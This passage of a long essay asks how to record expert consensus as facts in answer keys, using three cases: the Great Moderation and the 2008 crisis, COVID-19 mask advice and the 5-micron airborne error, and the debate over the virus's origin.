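Most of what these economists said about the past was true. The United States had gone through only two recessions since 1984, both mild, compared with four in the fifteen years before. Macroeconomists had stopped fighting, and banks had sold a lot of credit risk.

They wrongly inferred from this that the calm would last and that the sale of risk had made the system as a whole safer. In the recession that followed, American output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. That was far milder than the 1930s, when output fell by more than a quarter. Emergency action by governments and central banks was probably part of the reason. So one can still defend a weak version of Lucas's claim, that policymakers know how to stop a slump from becoming a depression, but it is much harder to defend his conclusion that better stabilisation would be worth almost nothing.

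Bernanke had been more careful than his reputation suggests. He set out three explanations for the calm: changes in the structure of the economy, better policy, and good luck. If it was luck, he said, volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who favoured luck, had simulated the years after 1984 with the monetary policy of the years before 1979 and found that output would have been about as steady as it was. Bernanke replied that shocks to the economy had not obviously become smaller, and that good policy can make a shock look smaller in the data. But he said that "no consensus has yet formed" on the cause.

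The economist Bryan Caplan reread the speech during the crisis. In Econlib's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight*, he conceded that "luck looms large" but still expected the decades after 1984 to turn out steadier on average than 1960–83.

An answer key written in 2004 could therefore have included the claim that output had been steadier since 1984. But a modeller who also marked "better policy has made the economy stable" as true would have gone beyond what the experts agreed on and treated Bernanke's preferred explanation as fact.

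### How a crash came to look impossible

The standard model that Blanchard described has three equations. One relates spending to interest rates and expected income, one relates inflation to spending and expected inflation, and one describes how the central bank sets interest rates. The basic version has no banks, household defaults or unemployment. Blanchard called the first two equations "patently false" as descriptions of behaviour, but thought economists could learn from the model and add what it lacked.

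Economists did know about banking crises. Blanchard's paper cites a standard theory of bank runs from 1983 and a 1989 paper in which Bernanke and Mark Gertler showed how losses among borrowers can deepen a slump. But these ideas were extensions, left out of the model most economists started from.

Researchers also tended to fit their models to the years after about 1984, since policy seemed to work differently from then on. To see how much this choice matters, suppose an economy grows by 3% a year on average. The standard deviation of growth is 3 percentage points over the economy's whole history but only 1.5 over the last two decades, the same halving that Bernanke reported. A modeller who assumes that growth follows a bell curve wants to know how often output will shrink by 3% or more in a year, a slightly worse fall than the United States had in 2009.

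| Data used | Distance below average growth | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 2 standard deviations | Once in 44 years |
| Last two decades | 4 standard deviations | Once in 32,000 years |

The calm decades can't justify the second answer. Suppose that a banking panic has a constant 2% chance of starting in any year. The probability of twenty years without a panic is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. So one would usually see two quiet decades even if nothing had become safer. If half of all panics shrink output by at least 3%, panics alone will cause a drop that large about once a century.

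Lucas's figure has a related gap, because his data started in 1947 and so his σ includes no depression. If there were a 1-in-50 chance each year of a slump that cut that year's consumption by a fifth, removing that chance would be worth 0.02 × −ln(0.8), or about 0.45% of consumption, roughly nine times his estimate for removing all ordinary fluctuations. Lucas was asking only about improvements on the postwar record, so he made no arithmetical mistake, but his small estimate depends on his premise that depressions were over.

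### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's research director, argued there that modern finance might have made the world riskier. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began with how people in finance are paid. Bankers in the 1950s earned mostly fixed salaries and risked losing depositors if they did something foolish. Modern investment managers gain much more from beating their rivals than they lose from falling behind.

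These incentives reward managers for taking risks that rarely show. For example, a manager can collect fees for guaranteeing other people's debts, which looks like skill until the borrowers default. Managers also have a reason to copy each other, since nobody looks bad for losing money when everyone else does. Banks still carried risk too, because they typically kept the part of each loan package that took the first losses and promised emergency credit to companies that might all need it at once.

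Rajan concluded that these changes might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He also rejected in advance the main argument for complacency, saying "the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". He suggested requiring managers to keep perhaps a tenth of their pay invested in the funds they ran, and to leave it there until a year after they left.

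Another Federal Reserve governor, Kohn (2005), gave the formal reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, under which firms protecting their own interests usually control risk better than regulators do. He cited the Great Moderation as a sign that finance had made the economy more resilient, and noted that lending had continued between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices collapsed and defaults rose. He also pointed out that Japan, which had kept the bank-based finance that Rajan thought safer, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy in the previous fifteen years.

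According to The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, reportedly called the warnings misguided or Luddite.

Kohn's case was reasonable, and the point about Japan was good. But he took the calm as evidence that the system was safe, when Rajan had argued that a system with hidden risks looks just as calm until those risks materialise. Kohn could cite only one mild test of the system, and Rajan had also asked whether recent shocks had hit the right places to test it, since a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit.

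Seven months later the IMF's directors endorsed the view that their own research director had questioned. But they also warned that no severe downturn had yet tested the new markets, that nobody had good data on where the risks had gone, and that subprime mortgages were the main worry in housing. A modeller who copied only their conclusion into an answer key would have left out all three warnings.

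### What changed minds

The crisis changed most minds. In October 2008 Greenspan told a congressional committee that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders, and he acknowledged a flaw in his view of how markets work. The belief that self-interest would provide this protection was the core of the doctrine Kohn had defended.

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund had missed the danger, and blamed groupthink, intellectual capture and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely. If it was right, the IMF's economists had partly taken that belief from one another, so their agreement before 2008 was much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent economists would have been.

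The IMF also revised its estimate of the fiscal multiplier, which matters directly to voters. The multiplier is the change in output when a government changes its spending or taxes by one unit of money. In its October 2012 *World Economic Outlook*, the Fund reported that forecasters had been using multipliers of about 0.5, while the results since the recession implied 0.9 to 1.7. Under the new range, a government that cuts its deficit by 3% of GDP should expect to lose between 2.7% and 5.1% of output, compared with 1.5% under the old figure. An estimate of what an informed public wanted in 2010 would probably have overstated support for quick cuts if its answer key contained the old figure.

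Despite this revision, 0.5 may have been right before 2008. Central banks normally soften the effect of spending cuts by lowering interest rates, but after 2008 many rates were already close to zero. If the key had given the multiplier along with the conditions it assumed, its users would have known to question the figure when those conditions changed.

Early in the crisis, Lucas conceded to *Time* that its extent had surprised him and that he would have written his address differently had he foreseen it. In 2009, however, he defended the field in *The Economist*. He argued that no model will ever forecast a sudden fall in asset prices, because if people trusted the forecast they would sell at once and the fall would happen then. This is a good answer to the complaint that economists failed to predict the date of the crisis. It doesn't answer Rajan, who gave no date and spoke only of how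 fragile the system had become. It also doesn't defend Lucas's own claim in 2003 that the central problem of preventing depressions had been solved for all practical purposes.

In *Convergence?*, Blanchard (2025) concedes that the profession "had missed the complexity and importance of the financial system", but says he would "double down" on his 2008 verdict because the shared framework was something economists could build on. So economists reversed their view that spreading risk had made banks safe, but they kept the framework and have since extended it to include finance.

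### Reiss against Brennan and Caplan

Brennan, who outlined the "simulated oracle", thinks economics contains knowledge that voters lack. He borrows a test from Caplan. Left-wing, right-wing, moderate and libertarian economists all support free trade, so he concludes that their support must come from understanding economics rather than from their politics.

Julian Reiss disagrees. In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts* (2019), he argues that social science has no uncontroversial knowledge, and he begins with the value judgements in apparently factual claims. In the textbook example, England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine, and together they produce more. But English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers lose their livelihoods. Anyone who says that trade is good for both countries has decided that the gains outweigh these losses. According to Reiss,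 even "free trade raises GDP" depends on value judgements, because someone has to decide what GDP should count and how much evidence is enough.

He next points out that findings in social science depend on the time and place, the length of the period studied, the alternatives a policy is compared with, and how the result is measured. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of fact. A "feeble" fact is the true answer to a fully specified question under agreed values, such as how free trade affected Victorian England's GDP over a few years, on a given measure and compared with given alternatives. A "robust" fact remains true when some of those details change. Policymakers need robust facts, but evidence usually establishes feeble ones, and economists who generalise from different feeble facts will disagree.

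Brennan and Reiss also disagree on how to read evidence. Brennan cites estimates that closed borders cost the world about 100% of its annual output. Reiss notes that the estimates come from just four models, two of which assume that migrants are inherently as productive as everyone else.

With so many reasons to disagree, Reiss thinks that any consensus among mainstream economists must be due to conformism. He lists four possible sources:

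- **Theory:** everyone has learned the same bad theory.
- **Method:** everyone accepts the same bad method, for example by dismissing all evidence except randomised trials.
- **Selection:** people with certain beliefs or values choose to enter the field.
- **Social values:** the experts share bad values, as psychiatrists did when they classified homosexuality as a mental disorder.

The events of 2008 count against Caplan's test. Summers had served a Democratic president, and Greenspan was a Republican. The "fresh water" and "salt water" schools, which had fought for decades over whether markets correct themselves, had come to use the same kind of model. Agreement across politics can rule out politics as the source of a shared error, but the error can still come from a shared model or from data that cover only a calm period. Brennan also dismisses some evidence that experts forecast badly,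 because the researchers asked hard questions rather than ones on which experts agree. But before 2008 experts agreed on a hard question, and their agreement made it look easy.

Reiss's account of conformism only partly fits the case. A shared theory that left out banks did mislead people. Method also played a role, since Blanchard complains that journal editors sometimes expect every paper to fit its mechanism into a model of the whole economy, which discourages close study of a single part. There is little sign that selection or bad social values did much of the damage. Whether banks could survive a fall in house prices was a factual question, though values did bear on how much evidence regulators should demand before acting. Rajan argued that regulators could not "forever plead uncertainty" if doing nothing might be very costly.

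Reiss's conclusion also goes too far. A consensus can come from conformism or from good evidence, and he does not show how to tell which. His main method is to find dissenters in other schools of thought, but almost any claim has some. Economists of all schools could check that volatility fell after 1984. And the most important dissenter, Rajan, was himself a mainstream economist who held one of the field's most senior posts.

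A finding by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales gives Reiss better support. In 2013, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, they asked leading economists and ordinary Americans the same policy questions. The two groups tended to differ most where the economists agreed most with each other, and telling people what the economists thought didn't change their minds. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that experts start from unspoken assumptions. Economists who said that a North American trade deal had benefited Americans tended to trust the government to compensate the losers, while many members of the public did not. A model that assigns everyone the economists' answer would also assign them the economists' trust in government.

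### Counting experts who share a model

Experts who share a model or a dataset also share its errors, so their number can mislead. Suppose that n experts make equally large errors and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is then about as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. If ρ is 0.1, López-Guerra's panel of fifty economics professors is worth about eight independent experts, and if ρ is 0.5 it is worth about two. Adding more professors would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody knows what ρ was for macroeconomists in 2006, but since many of them used similar models and the same two quiet decades, it was surely well above zero.

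An answer key should therefore record who counted as an expert, what their agreement rested on, and what people in neighbouring fields said. Three claims from 2006 would have looked very different with this information.

| Claim in 2006 | Who accepted it | Basis of their agreement | Doubts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output has been steadier since the mid-1980s. | Bernanke, Kohn and Rajan, among others | National statistics that anyone could check | Hardly any |
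| Better monetary policy is a main reason. | Bernanke | Models and the history of the 1970s | Stock and Watson favoured luck |
| Spreading credit risk has made the financial system safer. | The IMF's directors and Kohn | The recent calm, including one mild test in 2001–03 | Rajan's work on incentives; no good data on who held the risk |

Only the first claim belonged in an answer key as simply true. Powerful institutions backed the third, but the evidence for it came from a period in which it could hardly have failed.

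Deciding whom to ask is difficult even now. For his 2025 paper, Blanchard wrote to 50 mainstream economists, and 27 replied. Seventeen thought that macroeconomics was converging in the right direction, and six did not. He acknowledges that he risked creating an echo chamber and that his choice of people may have biased the result, but adds that the field's critics have no agreed alternative. He also notes that the mainstream has taken up the ideas of Hyman Minsky, an outsider who wrote about financial markets.

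A modeller can't give every outsider a veto, since most of them are probably wrong and nobody could have known in 2005 that Rajan was right. But Rajan had described a specific way the system could fail that the standard model could not represent. When a critic does that, more agreement among people who use the model doesn't answer the criticism, and the modeller should leave the claim open until someone tests it with other evidence.

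## Separating evidence from advice: masks and airborne spread of COVID-19

In early 2020 health authorities told the public not to buy masks, and a few weeks later they told people to cover their faces. Most of these statements were advice, which combines a factual claim with a standard of proof, a judgement about what matters and, in this case, a worry about hospital supplies. A change in any of these can change the advice. The direct evidence on masks hardly changed between March and June 2020, but many people concluded that experts had reversed their view on whether masks work.

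The authorities also made a factual error. The World Health Organization (WHO) denied that the virus was airborne, partly because of a wrong number that health agencies had copied from one another for decades.

### Mask advice from February to June 2020

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them (10News, 2020). He clearly wanted to save masks for health workers, but his claim that masks didn't protect the public went beyond the evidence, because nobody had yet tested them against the new virus among the general public.

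Many people wondered how a mask could be useless in a shop but vital in a hospital. One answer is that health workers benefit much more from masks because they spend hours close to infected patients. That would have justified saving masks for hospitals even if masks also gave shoppers some protection. Adams could have given the same advice without claiming that masks were ineffective.

On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended cloth face coverings in places where it is hard to keep apart, such as grocery stores. The CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* cites seven studies on undetected infections, spread by people without symptoms, and the amount of virus in patients' noses and throats. None of the studies tested masks. The CDC reasoned that people who can infect others before they feel ill don't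 know when to stay at home, so everyone should cover their faces.

The CDC was therefore answering a different question from Adams, who had written about protecting the wearer, while the CDC wanted to protect everyone else. It also accepted a lower standard of proof, since cloth masks were cheap and wearing them was voluntary. Supplies remained a concern, so the CDC still asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter out nearly all fine particles) to health workers. Adams acknowledged that day that the guidance "has been confusing to the American people", according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*.

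WHO took two months longer to change its advice. Its *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020), dated 19 March, attributed the spread of the virus to droplets or contact and did not recommend masks for healthy people in public. On 5 June, its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) recommended that governments encourage masks in certain settings where the virus was spreading, but also reported that there was still "no direct evidence" that masking healthy people prevents infection. The closest trials WHO had were of students in American university residences, where masks may have reduced flu-like illness but had no effect on laboratory-confirmed influenza.

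WHO based the new advice on studies of spread without symptoms, observational evidence from several countries, the difficulty of physical distancing, and "individual values and preferences". It listed making people feel that they can help among the likely benefits. WHO also supported health workers wearing a mask throughout a shift in clinical areas. No study had evaluated this, but WHO reasoned that the value people place on avoiding infection might outweigh the lack of evidence. When its expert group considered respirators, it also weighed cost, procurement and fair access between countries. It kept ordinary medical masks as the standard for most care, but allowed hospitals with plenty of respirators to use those instead.

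### The 5-micron error

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, WHO's director-general said that the new coronavirus was airborne, then apologised for using "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* explains that he was referring to WHO's advice on biological weapons, which classifies an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise. For COVID-19, WHO instead wanted firm evidence before accepting airborne spread. On 28 March it tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne".

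The denial relied on a distinction between two kinds of particle that people breathe out. Droplets, supposedly anything larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), were thought to fall to the ground within a metre or two. Only smaller particles, called aerosols, were thought to float. Basic physics contradicts this. In still air, a small sphere falls at a speed of

v = ρgd²/(18μ)

where d is its diameter, ρ its density, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. A 5-micron water droplet falls at about 0.76 millimetres per second, so it takes 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres. Speed depends on the square of the diameter, so a 100-micron droplet falls about 400 times faster and lands in roughly 5 seconds. The line between falling and floating is therefore much closer to 100 microns than to 5. Indoor air is also never still, and usually moves at several centimetres per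 second, which is much faster than a 5-micron droplet falls.

Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the 5-micron figure through decades of citations. Many documents gave no source for it. Those that did often led back to William Wells, an engineer whose 1934 work set the cutoff at 100 microns and never mentioned 5 microns. The 5-micron figure came from research in the 1930s and 1940s on how dust harms workers, which found that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs.

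Tuberculosis has to reach deep into the lungs to infect someone. In 1962 Wells's team published proof that it is airborne. They piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. A control group breathed the same air after ultraviolet treatment, and none of those animals caught it. For a time, tuberculosis was the only important natural disease that experts accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues think this is how the size of particles that reach the deep lung became confused with the size of particles that stay in the air, although they found no text that makes the connection explicitly.

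An older mistake made the error harder to notice. In 1910 the American health officer Charles Chapin argued that diseases which spread easily at close range must travel in sprayed droplets. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out, so either route would make infection easy at close range. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) argues that Chapin's influence led experts to accept droplet spread with almost no proof while demanding overwhelming proof of airborne spread. Experts took about seventy years to accept that measles and chickenpox are airborne.

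WHO argued in June 2020 that some hospital air samples contained the virus's genetic material but others didn't, and that genetic material alone doesn't show that the air contains live virus. This was a fair point about those samples, but Jimenez and colleagues reply that nobody has recovered live measles virus or tuberculosis bacteria from room air either, and that experts accept both diseases as airborne on other evidence.

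The error had practical consequences. WHO reserved respirators mainly for procedures such as intubation, which it believed produced aerosols. Later studies found that patients produce more aerosols by talking and coughing than many of these procedures do. Schools spent heavily on plastic screens, which block large droplets but do little to stop air from drifting around them. The campaigner Barry Jones told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a scientific group advising the British government had given the correct figure of 100 microns on 14 April 2020, less than three weeks after WHO's tweet, and that the advice "was ignored".

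A modeller who had looked up the 5-micron cutoff in early 2020 would have found it in many official documents and scientific papers. But these sources had copied the number from one another, so a hundred of them provided little more evidence than one. To check the number, the modeller would have had to read Wells or ask a physicist.

### How the correction came

According to Randall and colleagues, the CDC first used the words "airborne" or "aerosol" for the spread of COVID-19 in October 2020. WHO and the CDC partly accepted in April and May 2021 that airborne spread was important, but WHO's main scientific brief still contained the 5-micron cutoff in March 2022. In April 2024, WHO published new terminology developed with several public health agencies. WHO dropped the cutoff and now calls particles of all sizes "infectious respiratory particles". These spread "through the air" and infect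 people who inhale them or get them in the mouth, nose or eyes.

Some of the people who wrote this history also took part in the dispute. Lydia Bourouiba, one of Randall's co-authors, had challenged the droplet classification in March 2020. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since agreed with much of their criticism. It found in its *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, from March 2026, that the initial guidance for British hospitals "was flawed" because it assumed contact transmission and did not properly consider airborne spread. The summary doesn't go as far as Jimenez and colleagues, who call COVID-19 predominantly airborne. An answer key can therefore safely include the claim that the virus spreads through the air, but it should leave open how much each route contributes.

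The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that future guidance allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out. This is a sensible rule for acting under doubt, like the one for biological weapons. A hospital can treat a new virus as airborne before anyone knows whether it is. But a modeller who then recorded "the virus is airborne" as a fact would repeat WHO's mistake in the other direction. The inquiry also wants guidance to give the reason for each precaution, which would make the factual claims much easier to extract.

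### What the mask trials tested

Researchers have since run randomised trials of masks. In 2020 Henning Bundgaard and colleagues published DANMASK-19, a trial that gave Danish adults free surgical masks and advised wearing them outside the home. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in villages in Bangladesh. Mark Loeb and colleagues compared medical masks with N95 respirators among health workers in four countries. In 2023 a Cochrane review pooled the mask trials done by then, most of them on influenza and other common infections.

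| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANMASK-19 | Free surgical masks and advice to wear them, against no such advice | Infection within a month | 0.82 (0.54–1.23) |
| Bangladesh | Free masks and promotion, against neither, in 600 villages | Symptoms confirmed by a blood test | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |
| Cochrane, 2023 | Medical masks against no masks | Confirmed influenza or COVID-19 | 1.01 (0.72–1.42) |
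| Loeb and colleagues | Medical masks against N95 respirators | Confirmed COVID-19 | 1.14 (0.77–1.69) |

A ratio below 1 favours the first option in each comparison. The Cochrane review includes both the Danish and the Bangladeshi trials, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The confidence interval in DANMASK-19 runs from 46% lower odds of infection in the mask group to 23% higher odds, so the trial doesn't prove that masks don't work, although people often cite it as proof. Only 46% of the mask group said they had worn masks as instructed. The trial also measured infections only among participants, at a time when few other Danes wore masks. It therefore couldn't test whether wearing a mask protects other people, which was the CDC's reason for recommending masks.

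The Bangladeshi trial came closer to testing this, because it assigned whole villages. Promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. If the fall was due only to masks and was proportional to their use, going from no masks to universal masks would cut such infections by roughly 30%. Both assumptions are doubtful, partly because people in the mask villages also kept further apart. In villages given surgical masks, the fall was 11%, and it was larger among people over 60. The result for cloth masks was too imprecise to show whether they worked as well as surgical ones or not at all. A Norwegian trial published in 2024 found that 8.9% of people asked to wear surgical masks in public reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of those not asked to. But the participants knew which group they were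 in, which may have affected what they reported.

When the Cochrane review appeared, many commentators said it had shown that masks are useless. Its lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks make any difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded in March 2023 that the claim "masks don't work" was "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The review couldn't settle whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk.

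This distinction accounts for much of the disagreement among experts. If a mask works well but most people in a trial take it off, the trial underestimates the benefit to someone who intends to wear it all day. But a government deciding whether to issue advice should take poor compliance into account, because it affects how much the advice would achieve. Experts also differ on how much weight to give evidence from outside trials. Laboratory tests clearly show that masks stop particles, and advocates see little reason to ignore this just because trials are imprecise. Sceptics reply that many treatments that ought to work have failed in trials.

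The same disagreement arises over types of mask. In the tests that WHO reviewed, cloth stopped between 0.7% and 60% of particles, while respirators must stop at least 94% or 95% and fit tightly around the face. If the virus travels in aerosols, respirators should protect much better. Loeb's trial didn't establish whether they did, because it was too small to rule out a useful advantage and its participants could also have caught the virus outside work. British officials disagreed about this during the pandemic. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* reports minutes from December 2020 in which Colin Brown of Public Health England, then the national public health agency, raised a "precautionary approach" because the understanding of aerosols had changed. His argument was about what to do while the evidence was weak, and a trial can inform that decision but can't settle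 it.

Together, the trials suggest that promoting surgical masks can modestly reduce infections in some settings, though the uncertainty is wide. They don't show that masks are useless, and they don't support a confident estimate of the effect of universal masking.

### What informed people wanted in March 2020

Suppose that in mid-March 2020 a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the government should encourage cloth face coverings in shops. If they knew exactly what was then known, 600 would support this cheap precaution even without proof that it works, and 400 would want direct evidence first. Informed support is therefore 60%.

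Suppose a language model estimates their informed preferences using the fixed fact "masks are not recommended". It will probably infer that masks have no benefit, and so that none of the 600 has a reason to support the policy. Its estimate of support could fall from 60% to nearly zero. The 600 would look misinformed, although they disagree with the officials only about how much proof a precaution needs. A statistical model with the same item in its quiz would make a similar error, because it would give higher scores to people who repeat the official advice and so count trust in officials as knowledge.

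The mistake would be easy to miss. If the pollster also asked whether to reserve surgical masks for hospitals, most of the 600 might well say yes, and the model's answer would be the same. That answer would be right for the wrong reason, since the shortage affected surgical masks and not cloth.

On 3 April the CDC changed its advice on masks. A modeller who updated the entry that day would have seen informed support for cloth coverings jump, although no trial of masks against COVID-19 had appeared since the earlier advice. A modeller who followed WHO would have waited until 5 June, so for two months the two models would have produced opposite estimates of what the same informed public wanted.

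An answer key that stores the evidence avoids this.

| Entry | March 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can spread the virus before they have symptoms. | Early reports suggest it | True |
| Promoting masks in public reduces infections. | No direct trials | Probably a modest reduction with surgical masks; unclear for cloth |
| Hospitals are short of masks. | True | No longer true in general |
| The virus can spread through the air across a room. | Disputed; should be open | True |
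| Governments should advise people to wear masks. | Leave out | Leave out |

Reiss could object that even this key contains value judgements, because somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to write "probably". Storing the trial results with their uncertainty intervals reduces this problem, because the model can then apply each person's own standard of proof. To measure that standard, the survey would need to ask people how much evidence they want before accepting a precaution and how their answer changes with how burdensome the precaution is. A quiz about the Speaker of the House can't provide this information.

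## Leaving an open question open: the origin of COVID-19

In early 2020 prominent scientists told the public that the COVID-19 virus came from nature and not from a laboratory. They haven't since concluded the opposite, and most specialists still think the first infected person caught the virus from an animal. But many people treated the question as settled before anyone had the evidence to settle it, and in 2021 they had to reopen it. A modeller who responded by changing "natural" to "laboratory" in an answer key would again be treating an open question as settled.

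### Two early statements

In February 2020 a group of public health scientists wrote in The Lancet, a medical journal, to condemn "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests, although one of them, Peter Daszak, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. They cited several genome studies as evidence, including a draft of the paper that became the best-known statement on the question, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020).

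Nature Medicine published the final version on 17 March. The five researchers had little evidence except genomes. They noted that the part of the virus's spike protein that grips human cells works well but differs from what computer models had predicted would work best, so a designer would probably not have chosen it. They found no trace of the ready-made genetic "backbones" that laboratories had used to build coronaviruses. Some pangolin coronaviruses had the same six key amino acids in the gripping part, so these could evidently arise naturally.

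The furin cleavage site was harder to explain. This is an insertion in the spike protein, 12 genetic letters long, that helps the virus enter human cells. No known close relative of the virus had one. Andersen and colleagues replied that more distantly related coronaviruses do, and that scientists had sampled only a tiny share of the coronaviruses in animals.

A laboratory could have started the pandemic in several ways. Its staff could have engineered the virus, grown a natural virus in cells or animals until it adapted, or accidentally caught a natural virus they had collected. The genome is good evidence against engineering and weaker evidence against adaptation in the laboratory. It provides almost no evidence about accidental infection, because an unmodified virus has the same genome whether it first infects someone in a laboratory or at a market. Yet "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2"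 concludes, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

Just before that sentence, the authors conceded that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories of its origin". The publicity was worded less carefully. In Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*, Kristian Andersen, the lead author, says that "we can firmly determine" that the virus arose naturally.

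### What the authors wrote in private

The Intercept's *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* (2023) quotes messages about the paper's development. On 2 February 2020, after the first draft, Andersen wrote that "accidental escape is in fact highly likely". The British research funder Jeremy Farrar later asked that the paper call a laboratory origin "improbable" instead of "unlikely", and Andersen agreed. On 20 February, after Nature had rejected the paper, Andersen told an editor there that a laboratory origin was still "a serious scientific theory".

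The authors say that new data changed their minds. Andersen also told Congress that Anthony Fauci, then head of the main US institute for infectious disease research, did not influence the paper. Scientists often change their minds within weeks when a virus is new, and the pangolin data did count against engineering, but the doubts returned after publication.

In July 2026 Rand Paul's Senate office released selected pages of later chats between Andersen and his co-authors. On 11 June 2020 Andersen wrote that the paper had been "pretty strong" and that he now had "less confidence in that statement". He explained that they had thought the virus would be hard to manipulate, but another team had built a system for doing it in under two weeks. They had also relied on a shield of sugar molecules around part of the spike, which apparently didn't exist. The pangolin argument still stood, and Andersen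 still believed the virus was natural. His co-author Eddie Holmes thought the evidence against a leak had become stronger since they wrote the paper.

That evening they exchanged odds, apparently for a natural origin. Andersen gave 70/30. Holmes gave 80/20, then 90/10.

Paul is openly hostile to Fauci and chose which pages to publish. Even Pielke, who thinks Andersen and his coauthors badly misled the public, grants in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* that none of this proves a laboratory origin. The odds are compatible with believing that the virus was natural, but not with calling every laboratory scenario implausible, because few people would call a 30% chance of rain implausible. An answer key entry of "probably natural, 0.7 to 0.9, June 2020" would have described the views of Andersen and Holmes better than their own paper did.

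### How a provisional view became a rule

On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove from Facebook and Instagram. Guy Rosen, one of its vice-presidents, announced the rule in an addition to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). The list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and Facebook warned that it might remove pages and groups that kept sharing either claim.

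Facebook withdrew the rule on 26 May, after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin. Nobody had found new evidence that the virus was engineered, but earlier that month 18 scientists had written in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover "both remain viable". Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that the change came as President Biden ordered an inquiry. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, also withdrew a 2020 verdict against the claim that the virus came from a laboratory, because more experts now disputed the basis for the verdict.

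The rule applied only to the claim that the virus was man-made, which had the strongest evidence against it. People could still suggest that a researcher had caught a natural virus. This distinction was easy to miss, and a news report on the rule's withdrawal was headlined *Facebook reverses course, won't ban lab virus theory*.

Facebook's system also multiplied any mistake by its fact-checkers. Software looked for copies of each claim they rated false, and in April 2020 about 7,500 of their articles on COVID-19 produced warning labels on some 50 million posts, or roughly 6,700 labels per article. Rosen reports that 95% of the time, people who saw a label in March did not go on to view the post. This is useful when the verdict is right, but if the verdict is premature, the labels hide objections that might have led someone to correct it.

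### The case for the market

The strongest evidence for natural spillover concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild mammals. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the earliest known cases and found them clustered around the market, including cases with no known link to it. Most swabs that tested positive for the virus came from the market's southwest corner, where the live animals were. A 2024 study in the journal Cell found genetic material from raccoon dogs, civets and other susceptible animals there.

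In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) used the virus's family tree to argue that its two early lineages entered humans separately. Two spillovers are quite likely if a market is full of infected animals. The virologist Angela Rasmussen points out that a laboratory origin would instead need two infected people to reach the same market.

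Critics answer that the two lineages differ by only two mutations, so one could have evolved from the other in people. They also point out that nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary virologist, reanalysed the market swabs in 2023 and found that those with the most raccoon dog material generally contained little or no virus. Defenders reply that officials took most of the swabs after the animals had gone and infected people had spread the virus around the market.

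The critics' most important objection is that doctors may have looked for early cases mainly near the market. In Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Worobey puts the chance that the clustering was a coincidence at "1 in 10,000", which assumes that the search for cases was not biased towards the market. If there is a 5% chance that the way doctors searched would have produced the same map wherever the outbreak began, then a laboratory outbreak would produce that map about 5% of the time. The map would then favour the market by at most 20 to 1, which is still strong evidence but 500 times weaker than 10,000 to 1.

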